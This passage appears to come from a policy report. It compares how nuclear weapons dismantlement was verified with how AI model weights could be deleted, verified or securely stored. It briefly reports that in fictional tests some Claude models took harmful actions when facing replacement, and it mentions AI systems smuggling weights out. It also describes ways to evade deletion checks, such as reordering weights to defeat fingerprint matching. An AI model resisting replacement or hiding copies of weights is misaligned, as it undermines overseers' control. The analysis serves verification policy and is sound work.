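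Mayhew and colleagues explain that Russia kept American monitors away from the most secret stages, when it took the weapons apart and cut the uranium into chips. The monitors could measure the material's radiation between stages, and they watched Russian workers turn the chips into oxide, then into a gas, and dilute it. Russian monitors watched American factories make the uranium into fuel. The United States had at first demanded more access, and that demand might have prevented an agreement.

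Russia could have enriched the diluted uranium back to weapons grade. It has large enrichment plants, and most of the work of enriching natural uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 4.4%. After the fuel was exported and burned, Russia could still make new weapons uranium, but not from those 500 tonnes. The deal also had a customer and an agreed final product from the beginning, which the American plutonium program has lacked.

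### South Africa dismantles its arsenal in secret

When South Africa's government decided in November 1989 to end its weapons program, it had six finished devices, plus the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. The fullest account is *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material to check that governments are not using it for weapons. All the devices were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. The first was meant for an underground demonstration and could not be delivered to a target.

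President F. W. de Klerk appointed a committee under Waldo Stumpf, the head of the state's Atomic Energy Corporation, to plan the work. It proceeded in this order:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 1990 | The plant that enriched the weapons uranium closes, and de Klerk orders the dismantlement in writing |
| July 1990 | De Klerk approves the procedures, and work begins |
| March to September 1991 | Armscor, the state arms company, returns the melted-down uranium to the Atomic Energy Corporation |
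| July 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| September to November 1991 | An inspection agreement takes effect, South Africa declares its nuclear material, and inspectors arrive |
| March 17–23, 1993 | Officials destroy most of the classified documents |
| March 24, 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the weapons |
| July 1993 | Workers fill two test shafts in the Kalahari desert with sand and concrete while inspectors watch |

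The South African government wanted to be able to deny that the program had existed. According to the physicist David Albright, quoted in the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Armscor moved the uranium at night, at first with military guards posted along the road, but it withdrew them when residents started asking questions. Workers then removed walls and part of the concrete floor at the weapons factory, known as the Circle, until its radioactivity was no higher than the natural background.

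In South Africa, technicians cut up or melted the sensitive parts and blew up the explosive ones. South African History Online estimates that officials destroyed 12,000 documents. It reports a later explanation that they wanted to stop any successor government from rebuilding the bombs. The apartheid government was negotiating the end of its own rule when officials destroyed the documents. The documents would also have shown what help the program had received from abroad, particularly from Israel, and that history is now largely lost.

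### How inspectors checked what South Africa had declared

South Africa's 1991 declaration listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium but did not mention weapons. Under its agreement, the country did not have to explain what the uranium had been for. Inspectors could confirm that the declaration was correct by weighing the uranium they were shown. They also had to find out whether it was complete or the country had more uranium hidden elsewhere.

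They began with a balance for each enrichment plant:

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses

If the waste and the declared product contained less uranium-235 than the plant had taken in, some of the product might be missing. In 1992 the figures did not match at either of the country's two plants. The inspectors could investigate only because the operators had broken their own rules by keeping 15 years of daily records. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from PNNL, an American national laboratory, members of the team recall using hand calculators to reconstruct the main plant's entire operating history. Laboratories in several countries, including the FBI's, dated samples of the paper and ink to check that the records were genuine. The team also had to measure the uranium in drums of waste.

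By September 1993 the IAEA considered it reasonable to conclude that South Africa's weapons-uranium plant had produced no more than the country declared. The discrepancy at the other plant, which made low-enriched uranium for power stations, was still unexplained.

Checking the weapons themselves was harder because they no longer existed. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer then working for the IAEA, did much of this work in about 30 working days. The team matched serial numbers on surviving parts to the logbooks kept when the devices were built. But nobody had recorded the dismantling of the demonstration device or the experimental models, and no records showed how much natural and depleted uranium the program had used. *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (Kelley, 2023) adds that the government allowed no questions about foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles meant to carry the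 bombs.

The team also advised that a part should count as destroyed if nobody could measure its critical dimensions or recognise its purpose, or if repairing it would take longer or cost more than making a new one. The inspectors likewise compared restoring the filled test shafts with building new ones. These comparisons apply the idea of restart time to individual objects.

Once the team had finished with the remaining weapons records, it trucked them into the desert and burned them. The South Africans said there were no copies, but the inspectors had no way to confirm this.

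### What South Africa kept, and what remained in doubt

The African National Congress, which was about to win the country's first democratic election, had pressed for full disclosure and was suspicious of de Klerk's announcement, according to the Institute for Science and International Security. De Klerk had also said that the arsenal was gone before South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, but the last of the uranium did not leave the weapons factory until September. Cirincione (2004) still saw open questions about the weapons complex a decade later. The IAEA did not formally conclude that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use until 2010, 19 years after inspections began. By then the agency had lost many of its own files on the case, and its staff had shredded the ones that turned up in 2008.

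None of these doubts is evidence of a hidden bomb, and Kelley found that South Africa's statements about its weapons were true as far as anyone could tell. But South Africa had initially stayed silent and had destroyed the documents, so later investigators had to rely on indirect evidence.

South Africa destroyed its weapons and their designs but kept the weapons uranium, the ingredient that is hardest to obtain, and has used some of it to make medical isotopes. BusinessTech's *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives* puts the remaining stock at roughly 220 kilograms, in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research centre. The original seven cores weighed about 390 kilograms, or 56 each, so the stock would be enough for nearly four bombs of the old design. Other governments have accepted South Africa keeping the uranium because the country cooperated and the IAEA regularly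 checks the material.

### Verifying dismantlement without learning the design

Inspectors watching a dismantlement need to know that a real warhead went into the building and that its plutonium came out. They must not learn how the warhead works, because the design could help their governments, or anyone who stole it from them, build a warhead.

A chain of custody helps inspectors confirm that the warhead being dismantled is real, since a single unobserved gap in its journey would allow someone to swap it for a fake. Inspectors identify the warhead at its base, seal its container and follow it to the plant. The seal may be a fibre-optic loop that nobody can open without leaving a trace, and some electronic seals record the time of every opening. Before the work starts, the inspectors check that the room contains no other nuclear material, then wait outside and measure everything that leaves.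 If only one container gives off the radiation of plutonium, the pit must be in it, and the inspectors seal that container too.

Radiation measurements can reveal secrets, because a detailed reading shows how much plutonium a pit contains and what kind. An information barrier is a sealed device that takes the reading, compares it with agreed limits and displays only a yes or a no. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed one under the Trilateral Initiative between 1996 and 2002. According to Mayhew and colleagues, it tested whether an object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Any large enough lump of weapons-grade plutonium would pass, so the device could not replace the chain of custody.

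The three parties never put the system into use, partly because neither side could trust the equipment after the other had handled it. The country that owned the warheads wanted to take the device apart to check that it would not leak secrets, and would not reveal how it did this. When the device came back, the inspectors could not tell whether someone had altered it to give false answers. A common proposal is to build several identical devices and pick at random which ones the owner takes apart and which one the inspectors use. Kelley writes that Russia and the United States might also have tolerated small flaws between themselves, but considered it too risky to expose designs to international inspectors from countries without nuclear weapons.

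South Africa used a simpler solution, limiting the number of people who could see its weapons records. It gave access to the head of the IAEA team and one expert from a country that already had nuclear weapons. The records were in Afrikaans, which the team leader could not read, so the IAEA's director also approved a Norwegian colleague who could understand it.

### How far the comparison with model weights holds

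Model weights are as central to an AI program as fissile material is to a nuclear one, but they lack almost all the properties that made it possible to verify dismantlement in these nuclear cases.

| Question | Fissile material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| How hard is it to make more? | It takes years of work in large plants | Copying takes minutes, and retraining takes months |
| Can inspectors work out how much should exist? | Yes, from plant records | They can estimate how many models a cluster trained, but not how many copies exist |
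| Can an instrument detect it? | Yes, at close range | No |
| Can it be made harmless but still useful? | Uranium can, but plutonium only in part | Not reliably |
| What could someone do with one missing item? | Build one bomb with a missing core | Make any number of further copies |

The last row matters most for deciding how much uncertainty is acceptable. If South Africa had hidden one core out of seven, it would have had one bomb, whereas an AI program that deletes 99 of 100 copies of a model still has the whole model and loses only convenience.

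The uranium balance worked because uranium cannot be copied. Model files can be, so inspectors cannot account for them in the same way, but they could partly account for the computing time used in training. A cluster of 100,000 chips provides 73 million chip-days in two years, and the five-month training run in the earlier example used 14.5 million. Inspectors with complete usage logs could add up the declared runs and look for a gap. If 5% of the total, or 3.65 million chip-days, were unaccounted for, that would be enough to train a hidden model with a quarter of the compute used in the example. The method could therefore expose a large undeclared model, but not a spare copy of a declared one.

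The sale of Russian uranium has no close parallel in AI either. Diluting the uranium removed its military use but kept its commercial one. A model's useful and dangerous skills are in the same file. Developers can train a model to suppress a dangerous skill, but others have often restored it with a little more training.

AI model weights are more like South Africa's weapon documents than its uranium because they can be easily copied. Inspectors could not rule out that copies of the bomb designs remained. They had the same problem in Libya in 2004, when they removed a set of weapon drawings, and Kelley says it is impossible to know whether those were the only copies. That doubt was tolerable because a bomb design is useless without fissile material, which inspectors could count. Inspectors could also count AI chips, but a stolen copy of the weights needs only a few chips to run. South Africa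 also said it had destroyed the software for its weapons-testing equipment. The IAEA's report only repeats that statement, and Mayhew and colleagues think eliminating such software would be much harder today.

Digital fingerprinting works better for files than for warheads. In Iraq in 2003, a French-led team copied the hard drives of trading companies and calculated a fingerprint for each, a short code that changes if even one bit of the data changes. The team left a sealed duplicate with the Iraqis so that either side could detect tampering. Inspectors could use a fingerprint to confirm that a sealed file of weights was still the one a government had declared. They would not need to read the file, just as an information barrier lets inspectors check a pit without seeing its details. But a fingerprint cannot show whether other copies exist, and a copy with one altered number would have a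 different fingerprint and work just as well.

Some of the procedures carry over to AI programs. A government should declare what it has before it destroys anything. *Toward Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (Pilat, 2024) recommends that nuclear states publish accurate histories of how much material they have produced, along with ways to check them. South Africa made its declaration late and spent years answering questions that an earlier one might have settled. For an AI program, the equivalent is a list of every training run, model, checkpoint and known copy.

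The program also needs to keep its records until inspectors have used them. The first of Kelley's six lessons is to preserve evidence until someone has analysed it thoroughly. Inspectors at South Africa's enrichment plant, for example, depended on logs that should not have existed. Some AI records would help a successor train a new model, so the government cannot archive everything. The IAEA team faced the same conflict and recommended keeping the weapons records for three more months before destroying them. An AI program could keep its access logs and storage inventories for longer, because they show where copies went without revealing how to build a model.

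Inspectors have to check model weights much faster than they checked South Africa's uranium. Uranium is just as useful in a bomb after 19 years, so a slow check was still worth finishing. By the time a two-year inspection of weights ends, better models may be freely available, and a hidden copy could have spread in the first hour.

The United States dismantled nuclear weapons before it had a lasting plan for their plutonium, and it put off deciding what to do with the material. A cancelled AI program could put off the decision about its model weights even longer, because storing weights costs far less than storing plutonium pits. During that time, every administrator with access to the storage, and anyone who broke into it, could copy the weights.

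## Deleting model weights and proving that they are gone

Deleting the weights removes that risk only if staff find every copy and erase each one so that nobody can recover it. If a court or a rival government wants assurance, staff also have to prove that no copies are left. Good methods exist for erasing a known copy, but nobody has a reliable way to show that a search found every copy.

### Finding the copies

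A large model exists in many places even when everyone follows the rules. Barnett points out that in ordinary training, developers run many instances of the model on different chips and save checkpoints throughout. If the program trained a trillion-parameter model for 145 days, as in the earlier retraining example, and kept one 14-terabyte checkpoint a day, the checkpoints alone would fill about 2,000 terabytes.

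Putting the finished model into use creates more copies of it. Each running copy needs about 16 chips, so a service with 10,000 chips holds about 625 copies in chip memory. Those copies disappear when the power goes off, but the servers usually keep others on their own drives so they can restart quickly.

| Where copies collect | How they get there | Why a search may miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Training storage | Engineers save checkpoints and test versions | Many sit in personal folders under informal names |
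| Backups | Automatic systems copy whole disks | Catalogues list dates and machines, not models |
| Serving machines | Each server loads the weights from a nearby drive | Technicians swap failed drives and return them to the supplier |
| Cloud regions | The provider duplicates files in case a site fails | The customer cannot inspect the provider's hardware |
| Contractors | Outside companies test or adapt the model | They have backups of their own |
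| Allied agencies | Military or intelligence partners run it on closed networks | Program staff may not have clearance to look |
| Altered versions | Teams fine-tune the model (train it a little further for one task) or compress it | The files have different names, sizes and contents |

Even a careful search can fail when there are this many places to look. If staff find each copy with probability *p*, and there are *n* copies, then

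chance of finding them all = *p*ⁿ

If there are 200 stored copies of the weights and a 99.9% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding them all is 82%. If the chance for each copy is 99%, the chance of finding them all falls to 13%. This calculation assumes that the misses are independent. They probably come in groups, since an inventory that omits a contractor misses every copy that contractor has.

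Copies outside the program are the hardest to recover. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on European privacy guidelines, treats sharing weights with a known partner as an irreversible release, just like posting them on the public internet. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about transfers between governments in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The receiving state finds it very difficult to show that its controls on staff and equipment are good enough, so the sender cannot be sure that nobody has copied, sold or diverted what it sent. A program that lets partners query a model on its own servers, without giving them the weights, has far fewer places to search for copies later.

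### What logs and fingerprints reveal

An access log records which account read a file, when, and from which machine. Investigators can use it to follow a copy from the main storage to a contractor's server, and then ask for the contractor's logs. They can't trace the copy any further once someone has moved it to a machine that keeps no log. An administrator with enough privileges may also be able to edit the records, and many organisations delete old logs to save space.

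Theft of the weights can look like a routine read from storage. If each of the 625 running copies restarts once a week, the servers read 625 terabytes of weights from storage that week. One stolen copy would add one terabyte, or 0.16%.

Some copying might bypass the logs. Barnett notes that an attacker could extract weights from physical signals such as a chip's power use, which is called a side-channel attack. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider, because the developer controls the hardware. Tamper-proof logs would therefore not fully reassure a government that suspects the developer.

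Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) aim for a more complete record in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They would put a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world to calculate hashes, or digital fingerprints, of all the traffic. An auditor could later pick any part of it and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility for checking. The operator could not substitute innocent data, because its hash would not match. The design also blocks subtler channels, such as messages hidden in the timing of data packets. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

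Such a device would miss a drive that someone carried out of the building. A government would also have to install it before training the model, because it could not reconstruct earlier traffic.

Staff can search for copies of the known weights by comparing their hash with the hash of every file on every disk. They can safely share the list of hashes with inspectors because nobody can rebuild a model from it. The public release for *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a project on removing the influence of training data from language models, similarly identifies large models by their hashes and leaves out the weights.

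Investigators can find slightly altered copies by dividing the file into blocks and calculating a hash for each. A one-terabyte file contains a million one-megabyte blocks, so if someone alters one number, 999,999 blocks still match. However, compressing the model or fine-tuning all of its weights changes nearly every block, and encrypting it changes them all.

Investigators can recognise many fine-tuned versions of a model by comparing their weights with the originals, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. They would need to keep a sample of the original weights until the search was over. A few thousand would be enough for a comparison but far too few to run the model. Someone determined to hide a copy could make the comparison much harder by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without affecting the model's answers.

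### Erasing the copies

The main American guidance on erasing data is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*. The final version, published in September 2025, refers readers to the engineering standard IEEE 2883 and other specifications for most technical details. The July draft, by Chandramouli and Hibbard, defines sanitisation as making data infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort" and divides the methods into three groups.

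| Method | What staff do | What it should prevent | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Overwrite all the storage that a user can reach, or reset the device | Recovery with ordinary software | The drive is damaged, or keeps data where users cannot reach it |
| Purge | Use built-in erase commands, a strong magnet or destruction of the encryption key | Recovery in an advanced laboratory | The commands are faulty, the magnet is unsuitable or a copy of the key survives |
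| Destroy | Melt, burn, dissolve, grind or shred the device | Laboratory recovery and any further use | Readable pieces remain |

Overwriting, which replaces the old data with new data, works well on traditional magnetic drives. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against the old practice of overwriting up to 39 times, because the repetition adds very little protection. Overwriting is less reliable on flash drives, which contain spare storage and move data around to spread the wear. In their example, a drive has 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, but the user can reach only 900. The other 124 gigabytes could hold a complete, working copy of a smaller model, or about an eighth of a one-terabyte model, which would not run.

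Built-in erase commands can reach a drive's spare storage, but staff have to trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. Strong magnets do not erase flash memory and may disable a drive without removing its data.

Destroying the encryption key is called cryptographic erase. The scrambled data stays on the drive, but nobody can read it without the key. Chandramouli and Hibbard say this typically takes a fraction of a second. Overwriting a 20-terabyte drive at 200 megabytes per second takes about 28 hours. Cloud customers don't have physical access to the hardware, so destroying the key may be their only option.

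Cryptographic erase, which means destroying the encryption key, is useful to a program that has lost track of its backups because it makes every copy encrypted with that key unreadable, including copies that nobody has found. It does not affect copies that someone made after decrypting the weights to run them. Chandramouli and Hibbard also warn against relying on it if the drive held sensitive data before encryption began, or if backup keys may survive. A typical key is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters, so an employee could copy it onto a scrap of paper. The program needs to encrypt the weights from the first day and keep the keys in a few secure devices that do not release them.

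Physical destruction avoids these problems but wastes hardware, and it has to be thorough. A bullet hole or a bend leaves part of a drive readable. Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend against shredding or grinding for all but the least sensitive data, because modern drives store data so densely that a fragment can hold a lot of it. That leaves methods such as melting and burning for drives that hold the weights of a dangerous model.

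Erasure is also hard to verify. Staff can read the erase command's completion report, but it comes from the device whose software they are trying to check. For flash memory, *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable test is to read every physical block, but that the time and cost make this impractical.

All these methods also depend on finding the copies of the weights. Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation already knows where its sensitive information is, and warn that if it doesn't, it will probably lose control of some of it.

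### Proving that a device is empty

An outsider who watches a technician press "erase" learns very little, since the screen could show anything. Cryptographers have developed a stronger test, called a proof of secure erasure. In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, designed one for small wireless sensors that might contain malicious software. It relies on the fact that a full memory has no room for anything else:

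1. The verifier generates enough random data to fill all of the device's writable memory, and sends it.
2. The device writes the random data over whatever was there before.
3. The device sends the data back.
4. The verifier compares the reply with the original. If they match, the old contents are gone.

Suppose a device with 1,000 bytes of memory keeps 10 bytes of its old data. It then has room for only 990 of the random bytes and has to guess the other 10. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of guessing all 10 correctly is 1 in 256¹⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁴. The device cannot make room by compressing the random data, because that data contains no patterns.

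Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also let the device reply with a short checksum. An ordinary hash would be unsafe, because the device could calculate it as the data arrived and throw the data away. Their checksum requires a key, which they put in the last few bits of the random data. The device cannot start calculating until it has received everything, so it must store the data first. On a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the fastest checksum took another 28.

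The verifier can save more time by checking a random sample of blocks. If the device has failed to store *m* of its *d* blocks, and the verifier checks *t* of them, then

chance of catching it = 1 − (1 − *m*/*d*)ᵗ

In Perito and Tsudik's example, the memory has 5,120 blocks, 51 are missing and the verifier checks 512. The chance of detection is about 99.4%. (The paper prints 99.94%, apparently by mistake.)

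A one-terabyte model hidden in a data centre with 10 petabytes of storage takes up one ten-thousandth of the space. By the same formula, checking about 46,000 random blocks would give a 99% chance of finding a gap of that size, even if someone had spread the model over hundreds of drives. Filling the storage takes longer than checking it. Sending 10 petabytes would take 93 days over a 10-gigabit link, or less than a day over 100 such links.

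Some of the method's assumptions are harder to satisfy in a data centre than on a sensor. The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has. A flash drive with 124 gigabytes of spare storage already violates this assumption, and someone could alter its software to hide more. The hardware must also be genuine, because an extra drive could easily hold a hidden copy of the weights.

The device must also have no outside help, because it could keep its old contents by passing the random data to another machine and fetching it back when the verifier asks. Perito and Tsudik suggest jamming the sensor's radio. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues instead time each reply, so that an answer from a distant helper arrives too late. One of their protocols also avoids the long transfer, because the verifier sends only a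 short starting value, which the device uses to calculate the data that fills its memory.

Timing would be much less useful for the drives in a data centre. A flash drive takes about 100 microseconds to find a piece of data, and a signal in optical fibre can travel 10 kilometres and back in that time. A helper in the next building that kept the random data in faster memory could reply just as quickly. Inspectors would do better to disconnect each rack from the network before testing it.

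Bursuc and colleagues also stress that such a proof differs from a tool for erasing data. It shows that the device has filled its memory with something else, but does not rule out recovery of faint traces in a laboratory. Inspectors worried about both incomplete overwriting and trace recovery would run the proof and then have the drive purged or melted.

Even a perfect proof of deletion covers only the devices the program declares. Inspectors could test every drive in every data hall and still miss a one-terabyte drive in an employee's desk at home. They would have no equivalent of South Africa's uranium balance to reveal it.

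### Deletion on a regulator's orders

Since 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered American companies to delete models and algorithms built from data they had obtained or kept improperly.

In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without proper consent, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The order gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from the photos. In 2023 a similar order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required the company to tell outside firms to delete what they had built from its images.

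Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records and further reports, and interview employees who agreed to talk. The order did not require an independent technical test, and the FTC is not known to have published one in any of these cases. Everalbum had little reason to cheat, because it said its newest model did not use the customers' photos, whereas a government deleting its best model would be giving up much more.

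The Cambridge Analytica case shows the risk of relying on written assurances. In 2015 the political consultancy assured Facebook that it had deleted data on millions of the site's users. In 2018 newspapers reported that copies still existed. Britain's data protection regulator then seized 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and took until 2020 to finish its investigation. Cambridge Analytica gave its assurance to another company rather than to a court, so it had less to fear from being caught.

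A company facing a deletion order might prefer to remove the influence of the unlawful data and keep the model. The reliable way to do this is to retrain the model without that data. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* notes that approximate methods can avoid retraining, but someone then has to devise a test to show that the influence is gone. It is easier to define what counts as deleting the whole model.

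Sworn statements work better within a country than between countries. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of earlier verification research notes that companies under domestic law tend to be less adversarial than states and less willing to break the rules. Officials risk prison if they lie to the FTC, but their own government may promote them for lying to a foreign inspector on its orders.

### What foreign inspectors could check

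Recent studies of how governments could verify AI agreements mostly focus on chips. Harack and colleagues think a crash program could make a few important data centres verifiable in about a year, and that wider coverage would take one to three years of intense work. A government that waits until cancellation to start preparing for verification would have to delete its weights before the verification equipment was ready, or keep them until it was.

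*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The others are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence. The system was designed to oversee the use of thousands of chips for several months. A hidden copy running on sixteen H100 chips would be far below that scale. The two eight-chip servers it needs would draw about 20 kilowatts at full load, which would not stand out in a city's electricity supply.

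A better approach is to limit where copies can go in the first place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests monitoring every running copy of a model by using strong security to stop the weights leaving a data centre, then watching that data centre closely. If the security held for the model's entire life, inspectors could search one site and have good reason to believe they had found every copy. Security and monitoring added later cannot provide this assurance, because a copy may already have left.

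Barnett concludes that if a state has trained a catastrophically dangerous model, others should monitor what its developer runs even after the developer says it has deleted the weights. This monitoring would have to cover even small clusters, and it might still not be enough. Barnett would prefer that nobody train such a model.

Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately, using existing technology, to count the drives and compare the total with purchase records. If the program bought 12,000 drives and can account for 11,940, it should explain what happened to the other 60. Most are probably failed drives that went back to the supplier, which may be able to confirm the returns. This check covers only equipment that the program bought, so it would miss a drive that an employee brought from home.

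People may know about copies that no instrument can find. An interviewer could ask storage engineers separately how backups worked, who had access and where the failed drives went, then compare their answers with each other and with the logs. Whistleblower programs could protect and reward employees who report a hidden copy. Scher and Thiergart consider both methods likely to be effective, because governments have used them in many other fields. Baker and colleagues are less sure, listing both among the measures closest to being ready for use but saying that success depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

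A secret training run would need many engineers, technicians and managers, any of whom might talk, but one person can hide a copy of the weights. Whistleblowers are therefore more likely to expose a secret program than a secret copy, unless somebody starts using the copy and has to involve others.

### The toxin the CIA kept

The end of the American biological weapons program shows that a small item can survive a presidential order. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce, in February 1970. The military destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

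The CIA had a small collection of its own, which the Army stored for it at Fort Detrick in Maryland. It included a shellfish poison that can kill a person in a tiny dose. Nathan Gordon, who ran the chemistry branch of the agency's technical division, had the poison moved to a CIA laboratory in Washington. It stayed there in a little-used vault until the agency found it in 1975, during wider investigations into the agency's conduct. The vault held about 11 grams of the poison, along with a few milligrams of cobra venom.

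Senators questioned those involved that September. Gordon testified that the toxin had been difficult and expensive to produce, and that he had not understood the order to cover the CIA's supply. Richard Helms, the agency's director at the time of the order, said he had told his staff to end the work. Investigators found no written instruction from Helms to destroy the material. A CIA list from 1970 recorded only about five grams, less than half of what was in the vault.

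An official who valued the material read a general order narrowly, and nobody checked. This did not require deceiving any foreign government, and the president was apparently unaware of it. In an AI program, a researcher who spent years on a model could easily do the same, keeping one checkpoint because a future government might want it. The deletion order should therefore name the agencies, contractors and file types it covers, and require each holder to confirm in writing that it has complied.

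The inventory error would also have misled an inspector, because anyone using the 1970 list would have stopped looking after finding five grams. For an AI program, it would be safer to build the list of copies from several sources, such as backup catalogues, network records and interviews, and investigate any disagreements between them.

The toxin was easier to find than a copy of a model would be, because it was in a labelled container in a government building and could not multiply. Even so, uncovering it took five years and a political scandal.

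### What a perfect deletion leaves behind

Even if the program erased every copy, it could use its remaining code, data, cluster and staff to train another model in about five months. The new model would have similar abilities but different weights, so its hash would not match any on the inspectors' list.

The most valuable part of the recipe fits in a file of a few kilobytes, which can list the model's dimensions, the mix of training data and the settings that worked. An engineer may remember the important details. Deleting this information from the servers makes a restart slower, but nobody can check whether it remains in a notebook or in someone's memory.

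Deleting a model does not affect other models that were trained on its outputs. Developers often train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also released six smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on a difficult American mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The smaller model's weights take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so they fit in the memory of a single H100.

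A deletion order could explicitly cover such models, as the FTC's orders cover algorithms built from unlawful data. Finding them all is harder, because an investigator would depend mainly on training records, and a small model contains no part of the original file to match against.

A model's outputs also survive its deletion. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, they would take up about 16 gigabytes at four bytes per token, less than a fiftieth the size of a one-terabyte model. A program that offered its model to the public would have left far more text in its customers' records. Any customer who saved enough of it could use it to train another model, and might not know that the government had deleted the original.

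## Keeping the weights in secure storage

Deletion is permanent and hard to prove, so some officials will prefer to keep a copy of the weights under guard. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on a blog about digital minds, cites estimates by three AI models that storing one copy of a leading Claude model would cost less than $100 a year. Vaults and guards would cost far more, but still very little compared with training the model, so the dispute is over whether the file should exist.

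### The case for keeping a copy

A country that gives up its best model may fear that a rival has secretly kept one. With a stored copy, it could respond within hours instead of the five months or so that retraining would take. Ministers might also agree to close a program sooner if they knew a copy remained, just as Ford argues that the American reserve of warheads made deeper cuts possible. However, after two or three years of progress elsewhere, the stored model would do little to counter a rival's newer one. The rival also cannot tell whether the copy is a reserve or part of a plan to break the agreement.

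Safety researchers may want to use the weights to learn why a model behaved dangerously, or whether a new test would have caught the problem earlier. They need to run the model itself for that, which exposes the weights in ways that storage does not. Supporters of deletion can therefore offer them a fixed period of research before staff erase the file.

A court or public inquiry might need the model as evidence. If the program harmed someone, saved test results would cover only the questions that people thought to ask at the time. Investigators in South Africa had a similar problem after officials destroyed the weapons program's documents. Access logs, fingerprints and transcripts can settle many disputes, such as who used the model and when, but investigators would need a working model to run new tests.

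Officials may also have misjudged how dangerous the model is. This is a reason to keep it, since they can delete a stored copy later but cannot bring back a deleted one. But theft is permanent too, because nobody can recall a copy that has spread. Officials therefore have to compare the likely damage from each mistake. Replacing an ordinary model that was wrongly deleted would take some months of computing, while losing control of a model that can help design a biological weapon could lead to many deaths.

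### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

Some people think a model might have a moral claim to be kept. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 4, 2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons. First, some users are attached to particular models. Second, researchers want to compare old models with new ones. Third, in fictional tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other way to object, and the company hopes a gentler retirement will make this less likely. Fourth, models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, though Anthropic calls this reason the most speculative.

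Anthropic also interviews each model about its development and use and keeps the transcript with the weights, but does not promise to act on the answers. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still talk to the model, and that the company set up a newsletter for the model's essays after its interview answers expressed an interest in sharing its reflections. Anthropic has not promised to keep every retired model available, because the cost of serving old models rises roughly in line with their number.

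The programmer Simon Willison dismissed the welfare reasons for keeping model weights as "bizarre science fiction" but was entirely in favour of archiving them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* and mostly defends the company. *Model weight preservation* takes the possibility of AI welfare more seriously than Willison does, but doubts that storing the weights would help. If scientists kept your DNA and later grew a person from it, you would not have survived your death. Weights contain a model's psychology, which DNA does not, but an exact psychological double of you in a distant galaxy would not keep you alive either. If what matters is a particular running copy or conversation, storing the weights does not preserve it.

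The essay still supports the promise as a precedent for taking AI welfare seriously. For a harmless model, even a small chance that preservation matters may justify the low cost, but that chance is too small to outweigh a serious risk of mass casualties.

Haggstrom's main concern in *On model weight preservation* is danger. The paper asks what Anthropic should do if it discovers, some time after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could be reckless, because a thief might steal them or an AI system might smuggle them out. Haggstrom concludes that the company should not have promised to keep them. *Model weight preservation* favours the narrower remedy of adding safety exceptions to the promise, and points out that people are more likely to believe a promise with exceptions than an absolute one.

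The promise lasts only as long as the company, so Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic arrange for someone else to take over the weights if it closes, until they are safe to release. The promise is also voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the companies with the best safety practices were retreating from earlier commitments. If a government built its national program around such a company, an order to delete the weights would conflict with the promise, so the contract should state which one prevails.

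### The case for deleting every copy

A stored copy can be stolen, and a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of theft is *p* each year, then over *n* years

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the chance of theft is 1% a year, the chance over 30 years is 26%; at 0.1% a year, it is 3%. But supporters of storage argue that a theft does less harm once other developers have equivalent models, so most of the danger is in the first few years, except perhaps for a model that learned a rare skill from secret data.

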